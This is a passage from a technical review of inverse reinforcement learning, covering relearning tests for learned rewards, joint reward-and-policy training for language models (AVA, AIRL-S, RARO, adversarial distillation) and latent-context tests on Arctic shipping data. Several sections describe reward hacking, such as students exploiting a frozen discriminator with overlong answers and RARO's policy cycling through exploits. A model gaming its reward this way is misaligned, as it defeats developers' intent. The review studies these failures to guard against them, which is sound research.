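The first policy's weights retain what it learned from earlier rewards, so its score reflects the whole training process. The final reward can score falling over incorrectly without affecting a policy that has already learned not to fall. Selecting settings by this score can make the reward worse. On HalfCheetah, it would mean choosing 8 million steps of practice, the setting whose reward trained the worst new policies.

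A new policy can fail a relearning test through bad luck or too little training, so the test needs controls. Several new policies should train on each frozen reward, and others should train on the true reward for the same number of steps. Training some of them for longer would show whether the frozen reward is slow to learn from or favours the wrong behaviour. A poor joint policy doesn't prove that the reward is bad either. In the Arctic shipping experiments of *Does Latent Context Help?*, PEMIRL's own policy reached 4% of its goals, while new agents trained on its frozen reward reached 59%.

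## Joint reward and policy training for language models (2024–2026)

A language model is already a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action, although some methods treat a whole answer as a single action. The demonstrations are written answers, sometimes with reasoning traces (the working that leads up to an answer).

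### What text does to AIRL's assumptions

When a language model generates text, each action adds a token to the existing text, so the dynamics are known, deterministic and the same for every model. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to find rewards that remain valid when the dynamics change, which doesn't happen in plain text generation. Agents that use websites or other software are an exception, because the model doesn't control the results of their actions. Even with fixed dynamics, a reward has to work on new prompts and, ideally, for training new models.

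Appending a token to a text has a deterministic result, so AIRL's score f can equal the expert's advantage exactly. AIRL's recovery theorem still doesn't apply, because text is not decomposable, meaning that not all states are linked through shared predecessors. Each text has only one predecessor, so two texts are linked only if they differ just in their last token. For example, "Dear Sir" is linked to "Dear Madam" but not to "Dear". Without discounting, moving a point of reward from "Dear" to every two-word text that begins with "Dear" changes no finished letter's total, so demonstrations can't be used to determine which token earned the reward. Making the reward depend only on the state doesn't help, since the text already contains every earlier action. This ambiguity is harmless when a model trains on totals for whole answers, but it matters when a method scores unfinished ones.

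The problem is simpler when the action is a whole answer, because the expert and the policy receive the same prompts and so have the same state distribution. The ideal f is then log π_E(answer|prompt), whatever the policy does. Most of the adversarial methods for text lose this independence from the policy because they leave the policy's probability out of the discriminator.

### Approximated Variational Alignment

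Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one. They use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that one answer is preferred to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. They then freeze the reward model and use its scores to train the language model, often with PPO. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

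Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, object that both approaches learn only differences between whole answers. Their method, Approximated Variational Alignment (AVA), adapts AVRIL, which learns a distribution over rewards from records alone. For each demonstrated token, AVA maximises

log π_Q(token | text so far) − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ log q(δ)

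Here π_Q is the softmax of the Q-values, q(R) is a Gaussian over the token's reward, and p(R) is a fixed prior. As in AVRIL, δ is the reward implied by the Q-values of this token and the next. The first term alone is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. The last term links the reward to the policy.

AVA uses a single transformer for both the reward and the policy. At each token, one output layer gives the Q-values and another gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward, so one gradient step trains both. For preference pairs, AVA also makes the rejected answer less likely and pushes the chosen answer's final reward above the rejected one's.

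Cai, Yuan and colleagues used this objective in two ways. In the first, they trained small networks, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and BART-base (140 million), and kept only the reward. They then used the frozen GPT-2 reward to train Llama-2-7B with PPO. In the second, they trained Llama-2-7B directly on the AVA objective. The preference data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AVA's model won, tied and lost.

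| AVA against | Data | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Bradley–Terry reward | Harmlessness | 9.2 | 81.7 | 9.1 |
| | Helpfulness | 1.8 | 97.2 | 1.0 |
| | Summaries | 18.5 | 66.3 | 15.2 |
| DPO | Harmlessness | 13.7 | 73.8 | 12.5 |
| | Helpfulness | 14.4 | 72.4 | 13.2 |
| | Summaries | 44.9 | 11.0 | 44.1 |

AVA leads in every row, but by at most 3.3 points, and the table has no error bars. The reward model's accuracy at picking the chosen answer improved more, exceeding that of the better of two standard methods by 0.01 to 5 points across six tests. Removing the divergence and the consistency term lowered accuracy on all six, by up to 9.5 points, so the variational part contributes.

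A version trained only on the chosen answers appeared to do best on two of the six tests, but five of its six scores match, to two decimal places, those of a variant that also used the rejected answers. This match may be a copying error. On separate demonstration data, AVA beat a DPO-based method by 57.2% to 35.9% on general instructions but tied with it on mathematics, at 44.3% each.

The paper presents these results as a sign that AVA reduces reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. The evidence for this is weak. AVA trains its reward and policy together on recorded text, so the reward is never trained on the policy's own mistakes. In the PPO experiments, the reward is frozen, as a conventional one would be. Hacking also typically appears as a policy trains for longer on the same reward, but the paper reports only final win rates.

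### AIRL for steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one usually requires labels for individual steps. *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) learns these scores with AIRL's discriminator instead. The discriminator takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step as input, and its formula includes the policy's probability for the current step. The policy trains half on the discriminator's reward and half on whether the final answer is correct. The correctness half uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

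The "expert" in these experiments is the policy itself. An automatic checker picks out its correct solutions, and these become the demonstrations. This gives the reward an unusually clear meaning. With an optimal discriminator, log D − log(1 − D) is the log of how much more common a partial solution is among correct answers than among all answers. By Bayes' rule, this equals

log [P(correct | steps so far) / P(correct)]

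If the policy solves a question half the time, but 90% of the time once it has written a certain step, the ideal reward for that step is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. A step that lowers the chance of success to 10% has an ideal reward of −1.61. In practice, the learned reward only approximates this ideal, because some stored solutions come from earlier policies. But the discriminator is essentially estimating the chance of success, and all its information about correctness comes from the checker.

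AIRL-S raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 48.9 to 57.5 on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, training with both the AIRL and correctness rewards gave a score of 80.2, compared with 79.4 for the AIRL reward alone and 76.6 for the correctness reward alone. Using the learned reward to choose among 64 answers from a different model raised that model's MATH500 score from 28.6 to 46.6, compared with 44.2 for the best reward model trained on labelled steps. This transfer is useful, but choosing among existing answers tests a reward less severely than training a new policy on it.

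*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) also sets up a game between a reward and a policy, in this case for agents with no outcome reward. But it expresses the reward through Q-values, as AVRIL and IQ-Learn do.

### A critic against a reasoner

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method for training a language model without a verifier. The discriminator is a critic that reads a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons in writing, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy.

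On the mathematics tasks, the critic earns 1 for naming the right answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it should name one only when it is more than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and the critic compares them with the expert's.
2. The critic practises on a batch of pairs, half of them new and half drawn from a store of all earlier answers.
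3. One GRPO update trains both roles on the combined batch.

The tests covered Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (a broad mathematics dataset), and poetry. The first two columns show accuracy, and the last shows how often GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the model's poem to the published one.

| | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
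| Original model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Best other method without a checker | 40.4 | 49.3 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

The mathematics results are strong evidence that a co-trained reward can capture more than style, because an exact check scored the answers. But RARO needs more training than a checker-based method to reach similar accuracy on Countdown, and each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath.

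Removing the store of old answers reduced DeepMath accuracy for the 1.5B model from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning. The policy had learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, reusing old ones once the critic forgot them. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic labelled every pair a tie. Without written reasoning, the critic also collapsed to constant ties, and accuracy was 35.9%. Comparing answers in pairs and allowing ties had smaller effects. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with every stabiliser, although the policy improved overall.

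### Adversarial distillation

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher. If the teacher is a commercial model, developers may see only its text and not its probabilities. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed generative adversarial distillation (GAD) for this case in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer. It takes a prompt and a complete answer and outputs a single score for the answer. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the teacher's answer above the student's.

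In the first epoch (one pass through the data), the student learns by supervised fine-tuning and the discriminator learns to compare the two models' answers. Two adversarial epochs follow. For each batch, the student writes eight answers per prompt and trains on their scores with GRPO, and then the discriminator updates on the same answers. For the scores below, GPT-4o rated a 7B student's answers to held-out chat prompts against reference answers, where 50 means equal quality.

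| | Score |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 48.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 49.2 |
| GAD | 50.8 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 |

The balance between the policy and the discriminator matters here, as it does in robotics. Without its warm-up, the discriminator gives too little useful feedback, and the gain over fine-tuning disappears. A larger discriminator did not help. A 3B student scored 48.9 with the Bradley–Terry loss and 47.9 with an ordinary classifier loss. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar had used the classifier loss earlier in 2025 to learn a reasoning reward from expert demonstrations.

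Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal score in this setup is

log [teacher's probability / student's probability] + a constant for each prompt

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The ideal gap between the scores for A and B is then log 16, or 2.77. This gap shrinks to zero once the student matches the teacher, as with GAIL's reward, whereas AIRL's f would keep a gap of log 4, or 1.39, however the student changes. But AIRL puts the student's probability into the discriminator, which might be difficult for whole answers because the log-probability of several hundred tokens is large in magnitude and varies widely.

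To steady the moving target, Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator batch with recent comparisons from a pool of 4,096. The student trains only on new answers. In the example, if the pool's answers are split 50–50, replay reduces the first gap from 2.77 to 2.01. Replay introduces a bias, because with the same pool there would still be a gap of 0.77 in favour of A when the student already matches the teacher. The bias should be small in practice, since the pool covers only about 16 steps.

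This change improved average scores over GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two students and three judge models. In the same experiments, GAD outperformed supervised fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points, so its benefit depends heavily on the student and the judge.

### Are co-trained rewards harder to exploit?

Ye and colleagues tested most directly whether the discriminator needs to keep learning alongside the student. They trained a discriminator on the answers of a fixed student, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. With a discriminator that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The frozen discriminator probably failed because it had been trained on few very long answers, so its scores for them were unreliable. A discriminator that keeps learning is trained on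 such answers as soon as the student produces them, and can learn to give them lower scores.

This result supports joint training, but the comparison was set up in a way that favours it. The frozen discriminator had seen answers from only one stage of the student's training, and a discriminator trained on answers from many stages might have lasted longer. Ye and colleagues also required an acceptable answer length when choosing which version of each model to report, which could hide milder exploitation.

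Answers grew longer under GAD. The 14B student's average on the main chat test rose from 322 to 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher. On another test, the student averaged 263 tokens and the teacher 149. The student also outscored its teacher on all four tests, which is odd because GAD rewards answers that are indistinguishable from the teacher's. GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, which may have favored longer answers. Length can't fully explain the scores, because supervised fine-tuning raised the Llama students' scores while making their answers shorter. Human raters also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons.

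GAD did not simply copy the teacher's phrases. Supervised fine-tuning produced more word-for-word overlap with the teacher but scored lower than GAD. A discriminator can still reward other surface features, such as tone or layout, when they distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's more easily than quality does.

A reward that is updated during training can also be exploited temporarily. In one run by Ma and colleagues, GAD's discriminator classified new answers correctly 89% of the time on average, but its accuracy fell below 50% six times in 748 updates. With the pool, this happened only once. RARO's cycling is more serious because the policy kept finding exploits that worked until the critic relearned to detect them. Joint training can correct an exploit after it appears, but the exploit can return if the discriminator loses the ability to detect it.

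Several methods from 2026 restrict what the discriminator can reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines human demonstrations with an automatic checker. The discriminator's score counts only if an answer passes the check, so a human-like style can't compensate for a wrong answer. The discriminator also trains only on passing answers, so it can't rely on obvious mistakes, and it uses a store of past answers to reduce cycling and forgetting. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) gives the discriminator only a fixed set of features chosen by the developer. Leaving out a misleading feature should make it harder to reward, provided the remaining features don't reveal it indirectly. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) instead uses no checker, and its only reward is a judge's estimate that an answer is a reference answer.

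Even if joint training prevents exploitation, the final reward may be easy to exploit once frozen. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov note that their critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. They use the final critic to choose among 16 answers, which raises the 7B model's DeepMath accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. But neither their paper nor the papers on AIRL-S, GAD and GAD's successor report training a new model from scratch on the final reward, the test that exposed relearning failure in robotics.

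## Testing whether the latent context is needed (2026)

Yu and colleagues built different goals into PEMIRL's simulated tasks, and such tests are still common. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained three or six expert policies per simulated robot and measured how well several methods sorted the mixed demonstrations. On Hopper, which had three behaviours, an extension of InfoGAIL scored a perfect 1 when given the correct number of behaviours and 0.36 when given six, where 0 is chance.

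Their own method found twelve groups on a robot arm with six built-in behaviours, because it also separated reaching with the elbow up from reaching with it down. It then learned a separate reward for each elbow position, although the true reward depends only on the fingertip, which shows that behaviours can differ without having different goals.

Nobody knows in advance whether hidden goals influenced recorded behaviour. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (August 2026), Vaidheeswaran and colleagues examined whether the behaviour of ships in the Canadian Arctic reflects hidden preferences or conditions already in the data, such as route and sea ice.

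### Voyages on a hexagonal map

The demonstrations come from radio position reports of 202 cargo ships and tankers, which made 3,186 voyages between July and October in the years 2016 to 2024. The researchers divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and the voyage ends at its goal cell. The state has 20 features: five for weather and ice, six for the ship's position relative to the map and its goal, and nine for fixed attributes from a ship registry.

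The training, validation and test sets contain 134, 20 and 41 ships, and no ship appears in more than one set. PEMIRL's encoder infers one context per ship. For each test ship it uses three voyages, which don't count towards the score. The researchers trained each model with three random seeds.

### A matched comparison

PEMIRL has both a neural-network reward and a context, so comparing it with a classical linear reward does not isolate the effect of the context. The researchers therefore added a version of AIRL with the same reward architecture and training budget as PEMIRL but no context. The table shows how well each model predicted the test ships' moves, with every ship weighted equally. The last column converts the log-likelihood into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the move a ship actually made.

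| | Log-likelihood per move | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | −1.852 | 15.7% |
| AIRL | −1.441 | 23.7% |
| PEMIRL | −1.621 | 19.8% |

The nonlinear reward raises the typical probability by 50.9%, and adding the context then lowers it by 16.5%. Without AIRL in the comparison, readers might have credited the context for PEMIRL's 26% improvement over the linear reward.

Much of AIRL's gain comes from avoiding extreme failures. On the ship where the linear model does worst, AIRL raises the typical probability from 0.6% to 22%. If every move counts equally instead of every ship, the gain from the nonlinear reward is 30.3%.

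A perfectly trained model could ignore a useless context and do as well as AIRL. The 16.5% loss therefore reflects the difficulty of training the larger model, and is weak evidence about the ships.

### An active but redundant context

PEMIRL did use the context. Changing only the context altered the reward 60% as much as changing the state and action did. A linear regression also predicted the nine registry attributes from the context with an R² of 0.63, where 1 is perfect prediction. The researchers concluded that the context mostly repeated information already available to the reward. This is plausible, because the encoder takes the voyage's states as input, and those states include the attributes.

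They then removed the attributes from every model, having stated in advance that a context might compensate for the loss. It did not, and AIRL scored −1.383 and PEMIRL −1.566, almost the same gap as before. The R² for predicting the hidden attributes from the context fell to 0.14. With eight context values and 41 ships, noise alone would give about 0.2 if the regression were fitted and scored on the same ships, so the context may have retained nothing about the attributes.

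However, AIRL predicted slightly better without the attributes than with them, so hiding them left little for a latent context to restore. Hiding a feature that improves AIRL's predictions would be a stronger test.

The linear model got worse, falling to −2.083. The paper offers a proof that the attributes cannot affect this model's predictions, because they stay constant during a voyage and so add the same reward to every step. But voyages end at the goal, so a constant reward per step can still affect behaviour, as it does in Hopper.

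### Ships or routes

The ships behave differently, and a ship's identity accounts for 33% of the variance in measures such as speed and straightness. To find out why, the researchers divided the variance between groups of voyages by the variance within them. A ratio above 1 means that the groups differ from each other more than voyages within the same group do.

| Voyages grouped by | Measure | Ratio |
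|---|---|---|
| Ship | All | 0.83 |
| Route | All | 2.45 |
| Ship | Speed | 2.47 |
| Ship | Turning | 0.38 |
| Ship | Straightness | 0.14 |

Voyages on the same route resemble each other more than voyages by the same ship do. Speed is the only measure on which ships differ strongly. In a subset of 330 voyages on 82 routes, subtracting each route's average cut the ratio for speed from 3.66 to 0.44. The researchers infer that ships seem different mainly because they sail different routes, and that ice slows whichever ship meets it.

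The subtraction may exaggerate this. If one cautious captain makes every voyage on a route, subtracting the route's average also removes the captain's caution. With about four voyages per route, some routes may have had only one ship.

More importantly, the model's actions include direction but not speed. Speed was the one habit that clearly distinguished the ships, so no reward in this study could explain that difference. A context might still help a model that also chooses speed.

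A smaller replication used 3,223 voyages in the Gulf of St. Lawrence, with one seed and no weather or ice data. The nonlinear reward improved prediction by 8.5%, but adding the latent context worsened it by 12.8%, so PEMIRL predicted worse than the linear reward.

### Planted preferences

The researchers also generated voyages with hidden preferences to check whether PEMIRL would find them. In the first test, half the ships favoured the north and half the south. A policy that received the true labels gained only 0.031 in log-likelihood per move, so a context could contribute little.

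In the second test, ships had hidden habits of moving in certain compass directions, and knowing the habit labels improved the score by 0.133. PEMIRL still scored lower than AIRL (−1.600 versus −1.480), and a classifier could not identify the habits from PEMIRL's latent contexts better than chance. These tests used one seed and ten test ships.

This PEMIRL implementation therefore misses a hidden difference that exists and would improve prediction. Its failure on the real voyages is weak evidence that the ships have no hidden preferences, but better evidence that adding this kind of context to this kind of data doesn't help in practice.

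The researchers did not use the original implementation of PEMIRL. PEMIRL's information term depends on the total reward of a voyage, which can grow without limit, so they capped it and gave it a weight of 0.01. Raising the weight to 0.1, the value Yu and colleagues used, improved PEMIRL by about 0.06 in the second test, but it still did worse than AIRL.

### Reusing the frozen rewards

The researchers then froze each reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. The table shows how often these agents reached the goals of held-out voyages within 512 moves. It also gives log-likelihoods, which differ slightly from those above because they weight every move equally.

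| | Log-likelihood per move | Goals reached by new agents |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid moves | −1.90 | 8.9% |
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| AIRL, matched to PEMIRL | −1.49 | 59.1 ± 1.1% |
| PEMIRL | −1.62 | 59.2 ± 5.2% |
| AIRL, original form | −1.43 | 80.9 ± 6.1% (state-only term) |
| PEMIRL, original code | −1.29 | 35.0 ± 24.0% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 61.7 ± 10.6% |
| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | – |
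| Recurrent network with voyage history | −0.82 | – |

The best result, 80.9%, supports Fu and colleagues' claim that AIRL's state-only term can train new agents, here with demonstrations from real ships. The environment also fits their theory because moves are deterministic and ships can stay in place. But the map and the effects of each move stayed the same, so the experiment tested relearning, not transfer to new dynamics.

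Unlike standard AIRL, the matched AIRL leaves the policy's action probability out of its discriminator and has no separate shaping term in its reward. This makes it close to GAIL, which probably explains why the two score about the same.

PEMIRL's reward trained new agents, as it had in Yu and colleagues' tests, even though PEMIRL's own policy reached only 4.2 ± 1.5% of goals, fewer than random moves did. This may be because a fixed reward is easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. AIRL's reward, which has no context, worked equally well, so the context was not what made PEMIRL's reward reusable.

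GAIL's 61.7% contradicts the claim that its discriminator is always useless as a reward. When training stopped, the discriminator may still have been able to distinguish GAIL's policy from the ships, in which case its output had not yet become constant.

The original PEMIRL code predicted moves better than any other reward-learning method, but its rewards were the least consistent. On one seed, the reward grew to values in the thousands, and new agents trained on it reached 9.3% of goals, about the same as random moves. The code's good predictions are also weak evidence about the context, because the original objective includes an imitation loss, the model's log-likelihood is close to that of plain behavioral cloning, and the variance of its contexts collapsed during training.

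The recurrent network predicted moves far better than anything else, so the state omits useful information. Part of that information is probably the ship's heading, which isn't among the 20 features but is easy to infer from earlier moves. Heading changes during a voyage, so a fixed context for each ship couldn't represent it.

### Planned routes

Reaching a goal within 512 moves is a lenient standard, because the real test voyages average about 85 moves. The researchers therefore also used the rewards to plan complete routes and compared them with the ships' actual routes.

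This reversed the ranking. The linear reward's routes stayed within about 46 km of the real ones and were 0.77 times as long. In the plotted examples, they followed the right corridor but never reached the goal. Routes from the matched AIRL and PEMIRL rewards were 12 to 14 times as long as the real ones. A planner may exploit errors in these rewards that the new agents did not find.

In the relearning test, new agents trained on the linear reward reached 38.5% of goals at their best, but this fell to 17.5% as they learned to linger in cells with high rewards. Plausible planned routes therefore don't guarantee that a reward will train new agents well, and a reward that does train them to reach goals can still give very inefficient routes.

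### Deciding whether to add a context

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues turn their analysis into a diagnostic for other datasets:

1. Measure how much the demonstrators differ, and in which aspects of their behaviour.
2. Measure the differences again after accounting for observed conditions, such as route and weather.
3. If the differences mostly disappear, start with a shared reward that is as flexible as the context model's. If they persist, try a latent context.
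4. After training a context model, check whether the context varies, whether it changes the reward, and whether it merely repeats observed features.

They also recommend comparing the context model with an equally flexible shared reward on prediction, planned routes and the training of new agents.

The researchers developed the diagnostic after their main experiments and have not shown a case where it correctly recommends a context. It also has no threshold for how much remaining variation justifies adding one. The amount of variation can also mislead. At its strongest, the planted north–south preference accounted for 32% of the variance in behaviour, about as much as ship identity does in the real data, but knowing the preference barely improved prediction. Where demonstrators have labels, giving those labels to a policy would be a useful extra check.

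*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) examines how much context is needed rather than whether any is needed. In its example, doctors use blood pressure to choose between two treatments, but the records omit it, so some choices look like mistakes. The method first fits one reward to all the patients and freezes it, then finds the smallest adjustment to each patient's reward that makes the remaining decisions look nearly optimal. The adjustments estimate the least information that could be missing, assuming that the doctors chose well, so any errors the doctors made are counted as missing information.

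### Evidence from other recorded behaviour

The Arctic study covers one kind of environment and defines context by ship. Driving data gives a similar result for prediction but shows clearer individual differences. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 4,121 drives by 465 people for *DriveDNA*. Driving conditions and vehicle type explained 29–60% of the variance in simple measures of behaviour. Under matched conditions, a trained network still ranked a pair of clips from the same driver above a pair from different drivers 81% of the time, compared with 94% without matching.

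Recognising drivers barely helped to predict what they would do. Examples of a person's driving reduced the prediction error five seconds ahead by 0.8 ± 0.5%, and the representation that best identified drivers gave no gain. The predicted probabilities improved more consistently. Wang and colleagues tested prediction and did not infer rewards, but their results show that a context can capture a real personal style and still add little to prediction.

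The clinical evidence is more limited. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) found no detectable differences in its trained policy's behavior across groups of physicians in a preliminary analysis. It cautions that a physician's identity alone doesn't establish a distinct style of practice, because physicians also see different patients.

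People may also share a reward but plan differently. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modified AIRL to learn several policies that look different numbers of steps ahead under one reward. Another network mixes these policies according to the current state. On held-out episodes, the model's most likely action matched the person's 64.7% of the time in a simulated street-crossing task, compared with 54.9% for standard AIRL. In a driving task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Some of this gain may come from fitting the mixing network directly to people's actions, which standard AIRL doesn't do.

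The strongest evidence for hidden goals comes from behaviour in which the goal changes during an episode. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, studied ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth. Modelling the mice with three reward functions instead of one raised the held-out log-likelihood per step from −0.871 to −0.646, and the three functions corresponded to seeking water, returning home and exploring. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, four reward functions raised it from −2.52 to −1.17. The single-reward baseline already assigns a separate reward to every state and action, so these gains don't come from replacing a linear reward with a nonlinear one.

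They may still be too large because, as the paper describes it, the network that selects the current goal takes the current action as an input. It can therefore select a goal that fits the action it should be predicting. Sheng and colleagues report that a variant that predicts changes of goal from earlier observations had a comparable log-likelihood in preliminary tests, though its rewards were harder to interpret.

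Fixed differences between people can matter too. In a small route-choice experiment, *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) found that dividing travellers into hidden classes substantially improved the fit. In a model without learning, going from two classes to three raised the total log-likelihood from −914 to −848. Letting travellers learn from experience raised it further.
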